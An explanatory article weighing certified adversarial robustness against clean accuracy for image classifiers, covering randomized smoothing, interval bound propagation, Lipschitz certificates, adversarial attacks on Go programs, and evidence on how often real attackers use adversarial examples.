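# Moderate certified robustness or very high clean accuracy: which is more useful in practice

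## What clean accuracy and robustness certificates measure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual measure of its quality is clean accuracy (also called standard or natural accuracy), the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is a stricter measure. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a mathematical proof, called a certificate, shows that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer. Methods that raise certified accuracy generally lower clean accuracy, so anyone deploying a classifier has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

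In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) started with an off-the-shelf model that has no robustness guarantee and correctly labels 88.6% of the validation images in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they wrapped the model in a certification procedure, it labeled 82.8% of images correctly. For 71.1% of images, the label was both correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any alteration of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The wrapped model's figures come from 1,000 randomly chosen images, so the loss of about six points in clean accuracy is approximate. In return, the certificates give a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Carlini and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers often fall to nearly 0% accuracy when an attacker can make changes of this size.

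### Adversarial examples and threat models

Clean accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It is a good predictor of how often the classifier will err in use if the inputs there resemble the test set, and a weaker one if they differ, which is called distribution shift. It does not measure how the classifier performs on inputs that someone has tampered with.

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a model label it "gibbon", though people still see a panda. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) includes an audio example, a recording that people hear as a question about the time but a speech recognizer transcribes as an order to cancel a meeting.

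To prove anything about such attacks, one first has to say what the attacker can do. This statement is the threat model. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, give the version that most of the field uses. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and may replace an input x by any other input within a fixed distance of it. A norm measures the distance, and the largest distance allowed is the radius, written ε. Three norms are common:

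- l1 adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values.
- l2 is the Euclidean length of the change.
- l-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value.

A radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm and the size of the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an l2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 gray levels (the full range) in one pixel, 25 levels in 100 pixels, or 8 levels in 1,000. The radius of 0.5 in the example above allows half as much change in each case. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image, a change of l2 length 0.5 is about a third of a gray level per value. An l-infinity radius of 8/255, which is common for the 32-by-32 images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, allows all 3,072 values to change by 8 levels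 each. Such a change can have an l2 length of about 1.74.

### Local robustness and certifiers

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier F is locally robust at an input x with radius ε, meaning that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. This definition does not involve the true class of x.

A certifier is a procedure that takes a classifier, an input and a radius and returns yes or no. It is sound if it returns yes only when the classifier is locally robust, meaning that every input within the radius gets the same answer. It is complete if it returns yes whenever the classifier is locally robust. A no from an incomplete certifier can mean either that the classifier is not robust within that radius or that the method was too crude to find the proof.

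Some certifiers are both sound and complete, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of cases they search grows exponentially with the size of the network. Mangal and colleagues cite tools from a 2021 competition that could need five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network. Li and colleagues report a theorem that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee certifying even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would find. Practical certifiers for networks of useful size are therefore sound but incomplete, and researchers compete to make them tighter, so that they miss fewer truly robust inputs.

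Probabilistic certifiers draw random samples, so they can wrongly certify an input as robust, with a small probability that the user sets beforehand, typically 0.1%. Deterministic certifiers don't have this source of error.

### Two bounds on an unknown figure

An operator exposed to attack would like to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right at every point within the radius. Nobody can compute it for large networks, but attacks give an upper bound on it and proofs a lower bound.

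Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attacks that were tried. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a failed attack may have missed a change that would cause an error. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an example with an image of a handwritten eight. Projected gradient descent, a standard strong attack, ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points without changing the label, so a test using only this attack would have counted the image as robust. Exhaustive search over the same small range of changes then found a version that the network labels as a two.

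Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Every image it counts is robust if the certifier is sound, but an incomplete certifier leaves out robust images that it cannot prove robust. When Gowal and colleagues evaluate their own networks, they count an image as a failure if the solver runs out of time and a less computationally demanding fallback also fails.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, attacks make it misclassify 300 of those, and a certifier proves that 450 are robust. The true robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%, because the remaining 150 images have no known attack and no proof of robustness. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better certifier could raise the lower bound, without any change to the model.

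Mangal and colleagues prove that whatever an attacker does within the radius ε, the classifier's expected accuracy on the altered inputs is at least its certified accuracy on the unaltered ones. They assume that inputs of different true classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the true class is constant within ε of each input. The classifier is therefore right on an altered input exactly when it outputs the original's true class. Replacing the actual attacker with the worst possible one can only lower the accuracy, and counting only the inputs with certificates can only lower it further. The assumption is plausible for tiny radii but needs checking at large ones.

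The theorem concerns the whole population of inputs, and a test set is a sample from it. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error. With 95% confidence, a certified accuracy measured on 10,000 images is within about 1.4 percentage points of the population figure. The margin grows to 4.3 points on 1,000 images and 6.1 on 500. Researchers often certify only a few hundred ImageNet images to save time, so small differences between published methods on such samples are weak evidence that one method is better.

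### Randomized smoothing

The 71.1% figure above comes from randomized smoothing, a certification method that can start from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To label an image x, the user adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and takes the most frequent label. This voting procedure is a new classifier, g, and the certificate applies to g, not to f.

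Cohen and colleagues derive the certified radius for two classes, A and B, as follows. Suppose f labels noisy copies of x as A with probability p, where p is above one half. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and we must show that f still labels more than half of them as A. Since we know only p about f, we must assume the worst f consistent with p, which is the one that labels the smallest share of the shifted copies as A.

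That worst case has a simple shape. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, its boundary between A and B is flat and at right angles to δ. For A to have share p of the original cloud, this boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. A shift of length ‖δ‖ straight toward the boundary uses up that much of the distance, and the share of A drops to

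Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as the expression inside the outer brackets is positive. So the answer of g cannot change while

‖δ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A shift of length 0.5, inside the radius, leaves A with at least 61% of the votes. With a weaker majority of p = 0.6, the radius is only 0.13, and at p = 0.99 it is 1.16. With more than two classes, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the runner-up. Setting q = 1 − p gives the two-class formula. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the class probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any larger shift there is an f that fits those probabilities and changes its answer.

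Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. The original experiments used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability, p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. If the lower bound did not exceed one half, the procedure abstained, giving no answer. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because the lower bound on p stays just below 1 even if all 100,000 copies agree.

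The method doesn't depend on the network's internal design, which is why it was the first to work on full-size ImageNet images. It does require f to be accurate on noisy images. A network trained only on clean images usually isn't, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise added. More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image, which lowers clean accuracy. Their best ImageNet model for certifying a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had 67% clean accuracy, while their best for a radius of 3.0 used σ = 1.0 and had 44%. Carlini and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser was a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise from images, and neither part needed retraining.

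### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works on the network's internals and usually certifies l-infinity radii. It replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and passes these intervals through the network. After every layer, it computes an interval for each unit, wide enough to contain every value the unit could take.

Gowal and colleagues write each box as a center μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b moves the center to Wμ + b and turns the radius into |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The other common building block, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Since it never decreases, one can apply it to the two ends of the interval. At the last layer, the user compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other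 class. If the correct class's score is higher each time, no image in the box can get another label. The computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

IBP is fast, but its bounds can be loose. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. For x between −1 and 1, IBP assigns each ReLU the interval [0, 1], then computes a lower bound of 0 − 1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0, which gives [−1, 1]. It treats the two terms as free to vary separately, although they come from the same x. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the dependency problem. The computed interval can be much wider than the true range. In an example from *ReluDiff* (2020), the difference between 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1] lies in [−0.1, 0.1], but interval arithmetic returns [−4.1, 4.1].

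Loose bounds can fail to certify a network that is robust. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) work through a small network in which the rival's score minus the winner's score never exceeds −0.3 in the box, so the network is robust there. The IBP upper bound on that difference is 0.6, so IBP cannot certify it. The errors accumulate across layers, and Mao and colleagues prove that the bounds for newly initialized linear networks loosen exponentially with depth. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) attributes part of the looseness to non-invertibility, meaning that a network maps many different inputs to one output.

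IBP is therefore nearly useless on a network trained without it. Certified training solves this by including the bound in the training objective. Gowal and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of two losses, one for the original image and one for the worst scores that the IBP box allows. They start with ε = 0 and all the weight on the first loss, then raise ε and shift weight toward the second. The network adapts until the crude bound is nearly exact, and in 2018 this approach beat methods with much more refined bounds.

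The adaptation restricts the network's weights, as Mao and colleagues show for two-layer linear networks. The IBP box is exact only if, for each pair of input and output, all the routes through the hidden units push the output in the same direction. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is the simplest violation, since one route pushes up and the other down. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, the condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs of the overall weights free, or 199 out of 10,000 when d is 100. Training against the IBP bound directly lowers clean accuracy by suppressing cancellation between features, which networks partly rely on to make fine distinctions.

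Later methods relax the pressure, some by sending only a small box around a likely attack through the network during training, others by mixing the IBP loss with a loss on attacked images. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrained many of these methods under the same conditions, found that reducing the pressure generally gives better certified models at small radii. At large radii, reducing it carelessly can lower certified accuracy.

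### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. For a classifier the relevant output is the margin: the score of the leading class minus the score of the runner-up. If the margin at x is m and can change by at most K per unit of distance, then at distance r from x it is still at least m − Kr. The label cannot change while that number is positive, so the certified radius is

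R = m/K.

A margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4 give a radius of 0.5, provided the constant is that of the margin. If only the constant for the whole list of scores is known, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the l2 radius shrinks by a factor of √2, here to 0.35, because the leading score can fall while a rival's rises.

Randomized smoothing is also a method of this kind. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a second proof of its radius by showing that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). The noise limits the steepness, whereas the other methods in this family build the limit into the network.

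Finding K is the hard part. A fast way is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. For l2, the bound for a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) was an early paper to use the relation between margins and Lipschitz constants to certify large networks. But the product is tight only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can, which rarely happens. Small errors also multiply, so overestimating each of 20 layers by 10% inflates K almost sevenfold and cuts every radius to about a seventh.

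Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, train the network to fit the bound, much as certified training does for IBP. They add an extra "cannot certify" output, whose score is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the leading class, after the worst change within ε. If this score exceeds the leading class's score, the model returns no class. The extra output is never the right answer during training, so the ordinary training loss penalizes a network that is steeper than it needs to be. The constant K holds for all inputs, so the user can compute it beforehand, and checking a new input then takes almost no extra computation.

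A tight bound also restricts the architecture. The product of layer bounds is accurate when every layer preserves lengths, as rotations and reflections do, so designers build these networks from orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a convolution that filters one image channel, with wrap-around edges and a step of one pixel, preserves lengths only if it simply shifts the picture, possibly with its sign reversed. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts and scaled the resulting network to between one and two billion parameters. Standard attention, the core of transformer networks such as today's language models, has no global Lipschitz constant, so a designer who wants this kind of certificate must replace or modify it.

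A proof that a certifier is sound applies to its software only as far as the software implements what was proved. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the way Leino and colleagues compute their constants is not guaranteed to be sound. They use power iteration, a repeated multiplication that approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is slightly too small and a radius that is slightly too large. The 2025 certifier computes its own bounds after training, in a program with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

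### Training, release and operation

"Certified" can describe a model at three different stages, and Mangal and colleagues warn that papers do not always keep them apart.

Ideally, training for robustness would minimize the loss under the worst input change within the radius, but no one can compute that loss exactly. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs, underestimates it because the attacks may miss the worst case. Certified training overestimates it with a provable bound. Neither gives a guarantee about the finished model. Several leading methods use training losses that are not valid bounds, but their certificates are still sound because a separate procedure computes them after training. Training does determine the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) stresses that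 each method has settings that trade one against the other, so each produces a Pareto front, the set of models for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. A single published pair of numbers is one point on that front, often one that the developers chose to favor certified accuracy.

Before release, developers run a certifier over a test set and report certified accuracy. Speed matters less at this stage; Gowal and colleagues, for example, allowed an exact solver up to ten minutes per image. Certified accuracy describes the population from which the test images came, but an operator can't use it to tell which future inputs will be robust.

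A deployed system can run the certifier on each input as it arrives, so that the guarantee applies to the individual answer. The guarantee holds even if the input has already been attacked and the system never receives the original. If the altered input x lies within ε of the original, then the original lies within ε of x, so a certificate at x covers it and the classifier gives the same answer it would have given without the attack. This use requires a fast certifier, which favors Lipschitz bounds over smoothing, since smoothing takes many thousands of runs. It also requires a plan for inputs that fail the check, such as abstaining and sending the input to a person.

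### Certified answers can be wrong

A classifier that labels every picture "panda" is locally robust everywhere, at any radius, so it would pass every robustness check in operation. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet would be 0.1%. Its certified accuracy would be equally low, because that measure uses the test set's true labels and counts only predictions that are both correct and certified as robust. An input in operation has no true label, so its certificate shows only that the prediction is stable.

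Certified accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model's certified answers are right. Out of 1,000 images, the wrapped model of Carlini and colleagues gave about 711 correct answers with a certificate at radius 0.5 and about 117 correct answers without one. It failed on the other 172, and some of those failures may also carry certificates, which the published figure does not count. The share of certified answers that are right could therefore be anywhere from about 81%, if all the failures carry certificates, to 100%, if none do. To give the exact share, a developer would also have to report how many wrong answers were certified.

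## The case for accepting lower accuracy to gain a guarantee

In 2023, Mangal and colleagues concluded that research on certification was still worth the effort. Several of them had built certified classifiers, including the Lipschitz method with the extra "cannot certify" output. The group argued that a model is unfit for security-critical use if tiny changes can fool it, that only a proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet, and that making models larger will not remove the problem.

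### Small changes as a minimal requirement

The argument starts from attacks that researchers have carried out with eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, patches that make a vehicle's vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and web content that gets advertisements past an ad blocker. Many of these attacks far exceed the small radii that certifiers handle. Mangal and colleagues concede that the usual threat model is too weak in this respect, and also too strong because it lets the attacker control every pixel.

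Proponents consider robustness to changes that people cannot see a minimum requirement for security-critical models. Such a change does not alter the right answer, so a model fooled by one fails even against a very limited attacker. Meeting this requirement does not by itself make a model safe.

It would be hard to prove that a classifier meets a broader requirement. Ideally, a classifier would give the same answer for all images that mean the same thing to a person, but nobody can write that condition as a formula. A developer could train a second model to judge similarity, but an attacker might then fool both models. Norms avoid this problem, and they can sometimes cover larger changes indirectly. Rotating a photograph changes many pixels by large amounts, but it depends on a single angle, so a certifier can work with a range of angles.

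Mangal and colleagues also see robustness as a sign that a model relies on sensible features. They imagine a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. A network that changes its answer because of meaningless noise has a similar fault. They cite studies that link robustness to better transfer to new tasks, more interpretable predictions and stronger safety proofs for larger systems. These are weaker reasons to accept lower accuracy in exchange for a certificate, since some of the studies used adversarial training, which doesn't provide a certificate.

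### A lower bound that holds for every attacker

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that many early claims of robustness were too optimistic, largely because of faulty evaluations. Mangal and colleagues' lower bound does not depend on which attacks a tester tried, and its proof is short.

Let F be the classifier and T(x) the true class of an input x. Inputs arrive at random from the ordinary population. The attacker sees each x and adds a change δ of size at most ε, chosen by any method, including a random one. Two probabilities matter:

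- A, the accuracy under attack, is the probability that F(x + δ) = T(x + δ).
- V, the certified accuracy, is the probability that F(x) = T(x) and the certifier proves F locally robust at x with radius ε.

The theorem states that A ≥ V. To prove it, take any input x that counts toward V.

1. The certificate at x covers x + δ, so F(x + δ) = F(x).
2. Only correctly classified inputs count toward V, so F(x) = T(x).
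3. By assumption, the true class is constant within ε of x, so T(x) = T(x + δ).

Together these give F(x + δ) = T(x + δ), so the classifier is right on the altered input. This is true of every input that counts toward V, and such inputs arrive with probability V. The classifier may also be right on some other inputs, so A is at least V. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found δ, so the bound also covers future attacks.

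Step 1 requires a sound certifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes three exploitable flaws in Leino and colleagues' certifier software, two of them bugs and the third caused by floating-point arithmetic. One bug lets someone who chooses a model's initial weights make the certifier pass inputs that are not robust, even if the model then undergoes robust training. That person could publish the model with a false claim of robustness.

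The theorem also assumes that the attacker alters the inputs that arrive but does not choose them. An attacker who can choose which photograph to submit will look for one that the model misclassifies or cannot certify. In the ImageNet example of Carlini and colleagues, about 29% of images meet this description at radius 0.5. The 71% certified accuracy is an average over ordinary images, so it gives no lower bound on accuracy against this attacker.

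### When the true label changes within the radius

The proof uses only one of Mangal and colleagues' assumptions about the data, that the true class is constant within ε of each input. Checking separation, meaning that inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart, is still useful because the true class cannot be constant without it. If two inputs of different classes were closer than 2ε, the point halfway between them would lie within ε of both and would have to belong to both classes.

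Separation is also easy to measure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212. The common radius of 8/255, about 0.031, requires a separation of only 0.063, twice the radius. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, met this requirement after they removed three of its 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels.

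However, separation in a dataset does not prove that the true class is constant within the radius, because an attacker can create images that the dataset lacks. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, which is enough for a radius of 0.3 but not for 0.4. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that altered MNIST images within both radii, trying to turn one digit into another. Forty people labeled the results, and an alteration counted as a success when at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new digit. An automated method succeeded on 21% of images at radius 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while editing by hand succeeded on 88% at 0.4.

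They then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, the model's label matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The certificates were mathematically valid, but they guaranteed that the model's label would stay the same even when the digit had changed.

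Robust training can make a model more likely to ignore meaningful changes to an image. Among the altered images at radius 0.3 that people had relabeled, an undefended network gave the new label for 33%, and a network adversarially trained for that radius gave it for none. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that developers should therefore measure whether a model ignores meaningful changes, as well as its accuracy and its sensitivity to meaningless ones.

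The problem can also arise at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, even though the classes are widely separated. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of the images produced by a strong attack no longer fit their original labels.

A weaker form of the theorem still holds in such cases. If the true class can change within the radius for a share η of inputs, step 3 fails only for those inputs, and the same proof gives A ≥ V − η. For example, if certified accuracy is 60% and η is 10%, A is guaranteed to be at least 50%.

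### Whether larger models solve the problem

Mangal and colleagues argue that ordinary progress will not make certificates unnecessary, because larger training sets mostly add more ordinary inputs, and ordinary sampling hardly ever produces adversarial examples. They also point out that the largest models of 2023 were still vulnerable.

Later results agree. CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and their captions, classifies 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that a standard attack with radius 4/255 reduces its accuracy to 0%. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of the image model DINOv2, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, on finding matching photographs. Without a defense, all three scored below 1.6% under every attack in the study.

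Scale does help against attackers who know less about the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models against attacks made without access to the models' internals, such as geometric masks, image corruption and changes of artistic style. On average, a tenfold increase in model size cut the attacks' success rate by about 13 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training data cut it by about 3.

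Adversarial training also improves with scale, but the gains require a great deal of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model reached 74% accuracy under attack, while the best clean accuracy on that benchmark is close to 100%. They estimate that matching human performance under attack with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that size alone does not reliably improve robustness, though adversarial training works better on larger models. These results are good evidence that scale alone is not enough, but they are not a reason to prefer certificates to adversarial training.

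### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go shows how large the gap between average and worst-case performance can be. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but only after receiving two extra stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). A few years earlier, a Go expert had used a trick learned from another program to beat a KataGo program after giving it nine extra stones.

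That expert was on the team of Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an attacking program through games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It began with random play and faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo. An early attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, so the team blocked that trick and trained a new one.

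The new attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by playing Go well.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker then won almost no games, but it recovered with further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions and tried two more defenses. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network. The table gives win rates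 from both papers and from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move. More visits make it stronger, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 put it well above the best human players.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | Wang and colleagues |
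| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% of 50 games | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% of 400 games | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% | *Adversarial policies in Go* |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
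| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defenses did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained from an early checkpoint against the nine-round version, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Adversarial training also protected well against the attackers used in training, but new attackers kept finding variants that a human player would handle easily. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that deliberately foolish-looking play can beat the top programs, though his remark is not experimental evidence.

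None of these programs had a certificate, and it is unclear what one would certify. The attacker makes legal moves over a whole game instead of slightly altering an input, and Tseng and colleagues note that robustness has no obvious definition in Go. Their results support the premise that a system with excellent average performance can still have failures that an opponent can find, but they are not evidence that norm-based certificates would have prevented those failures.

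### Whether a moderate guarantee is worth its price

Even if security-critical use requires robustness to small changes, it does not follow that an operator should give up accuracy for a moderate amount of robustness. If the requirement is read strictly, it applies to every input, and a model with 71% certified accuracy does not meet it. Such a model may still be much better than an ordinary one under attack, but the operator would need to estimate how much better and whether that outweighs the lost accuracy.

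In the ImageNet example, the guarantee comes with about 58 extra errors per 1,000 unaltered images. An operator under constant attack gains a great deal from it, but one whose inputs nobody can tamper with gets the extra errors and no protection from attack. The minimal-requirement argument does not settle the cases in between, which depend on how often attacks occur and how harmful each kind of error is.

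Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid under the approach that Mangal and colleagues recommend. They think certification is useful mainly when developers train the model for it, because certifying an ordinary network afterward is usually too slow or too imprecise. They argue that this loss is not inevitable in principle, but today's certified models still lose some accuracy.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that most practitioners have not accepted lower accuracy in exchange for a guarantee. They note that companies deploy models vulnerable to adversarial examples, that certified defenses "are not widely adopted", and that the practical impact of the research is unclear. Two years later, *Position* (2025), which also favors further work on certification, judged that certification still had a long way to go before it would be widely used to secure AI systems.

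## The case for high accuracy without a guarantee

Companies that have not adopted certified defenses can reasonably argue that a classifier that gives up clean accuracy for a certificate makes extra mistakes on ordinary inputs every day, while the attacks the certificate covers may never come. On this view, an operator could often reduce the risk from those attacks more easily by other means.

The harm from lower accuracy on unaltered images is certain, and it grows with use. If accuracy dropped as much as in the ImageNet example from Carlini and colleagues, a service that labeled a million unaltered images a day would make about 58,000 more mistakes in that time.

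### Which attackers need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would limit themselves to small changes. Well over fifty recent papers on defenses had assumed attackers who do, and who start from an input drawn at random. Gilmer and colleagues went looking for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and they did not find a convincing one. The attackers they describe have much more freedom:

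- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border.
- A person on a building's list of banned faces can wear any disguise that the guards find unremarkable.
- Spammers and malware authors make their inputs from scratch, and these only have to deliver the advertisement or run the malicious code.
- A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold anything at all up to the camera.

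A subtle attack may still help some attackers, for example by delaying discovery. But an attacker who fails with a tiny change can try a larger one or start from a different input. Attackers often have easier methods too. Knocking over a stop sign takes less skill than painting a subtle pattern on it, and a good mask fools both the guard and the software at a checkpoint.

A defense against small changes can fail completely against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defense of the time, a network adversarially trained for an l-infinity radius of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels and left the digit clear, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random place and angle also fooled the network, in a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the model. A certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered the background attack either,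 because it changed pixels by far more than 0.3.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which an attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and waits for a mistake. Any defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. In the ImageNet example, an attacker submitting random photographs would need about nine on average to find an error in the original model, and about six in the certified one. They conclude that developers should assume a defense makes a system less secure if it raises the error rate on test data.

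Models might even become robust by becoming more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which networks were already about as robust in the l2 norm as their error rates allowed, so they could become much more robust only by making fewer mistakes. Nobody had shown the same for photographs. The experiment also suggests that accuracy alone provides little security, because an attacker could reliably find errors even in a model that was wrong less than once in 100 million random inputs.

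### How often attacks occur

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in records of actual use. The title refers to how researchers usually make these examples, by calculating from the model's internals how each pixel affects the answer. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

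They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for instance to recognize company logos. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 to human analysts because it was unsure about them. Two of the researchers had to go through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples.

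The tactics on the 100 pages were crude. Attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 of them, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other content on 20. On others, they had left out the logo or the name. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone had calculated the changes, but they add that only the attackers could say for certain. The sample contains only pages on which the detector had low confidence, so it would miss an attack that produced a confident wrong answer.

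Practitioners also report few attacks on machine learning itself. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17% had seen someone or something get around one of their AI systems, but only five people described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of the five described altered or misleading inputs. One of these cases involved job applicants gaming a hiring system. The other two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberate. About half of all participants thought an attack on their systems was unlikely or very unlikely in the next 12 months.

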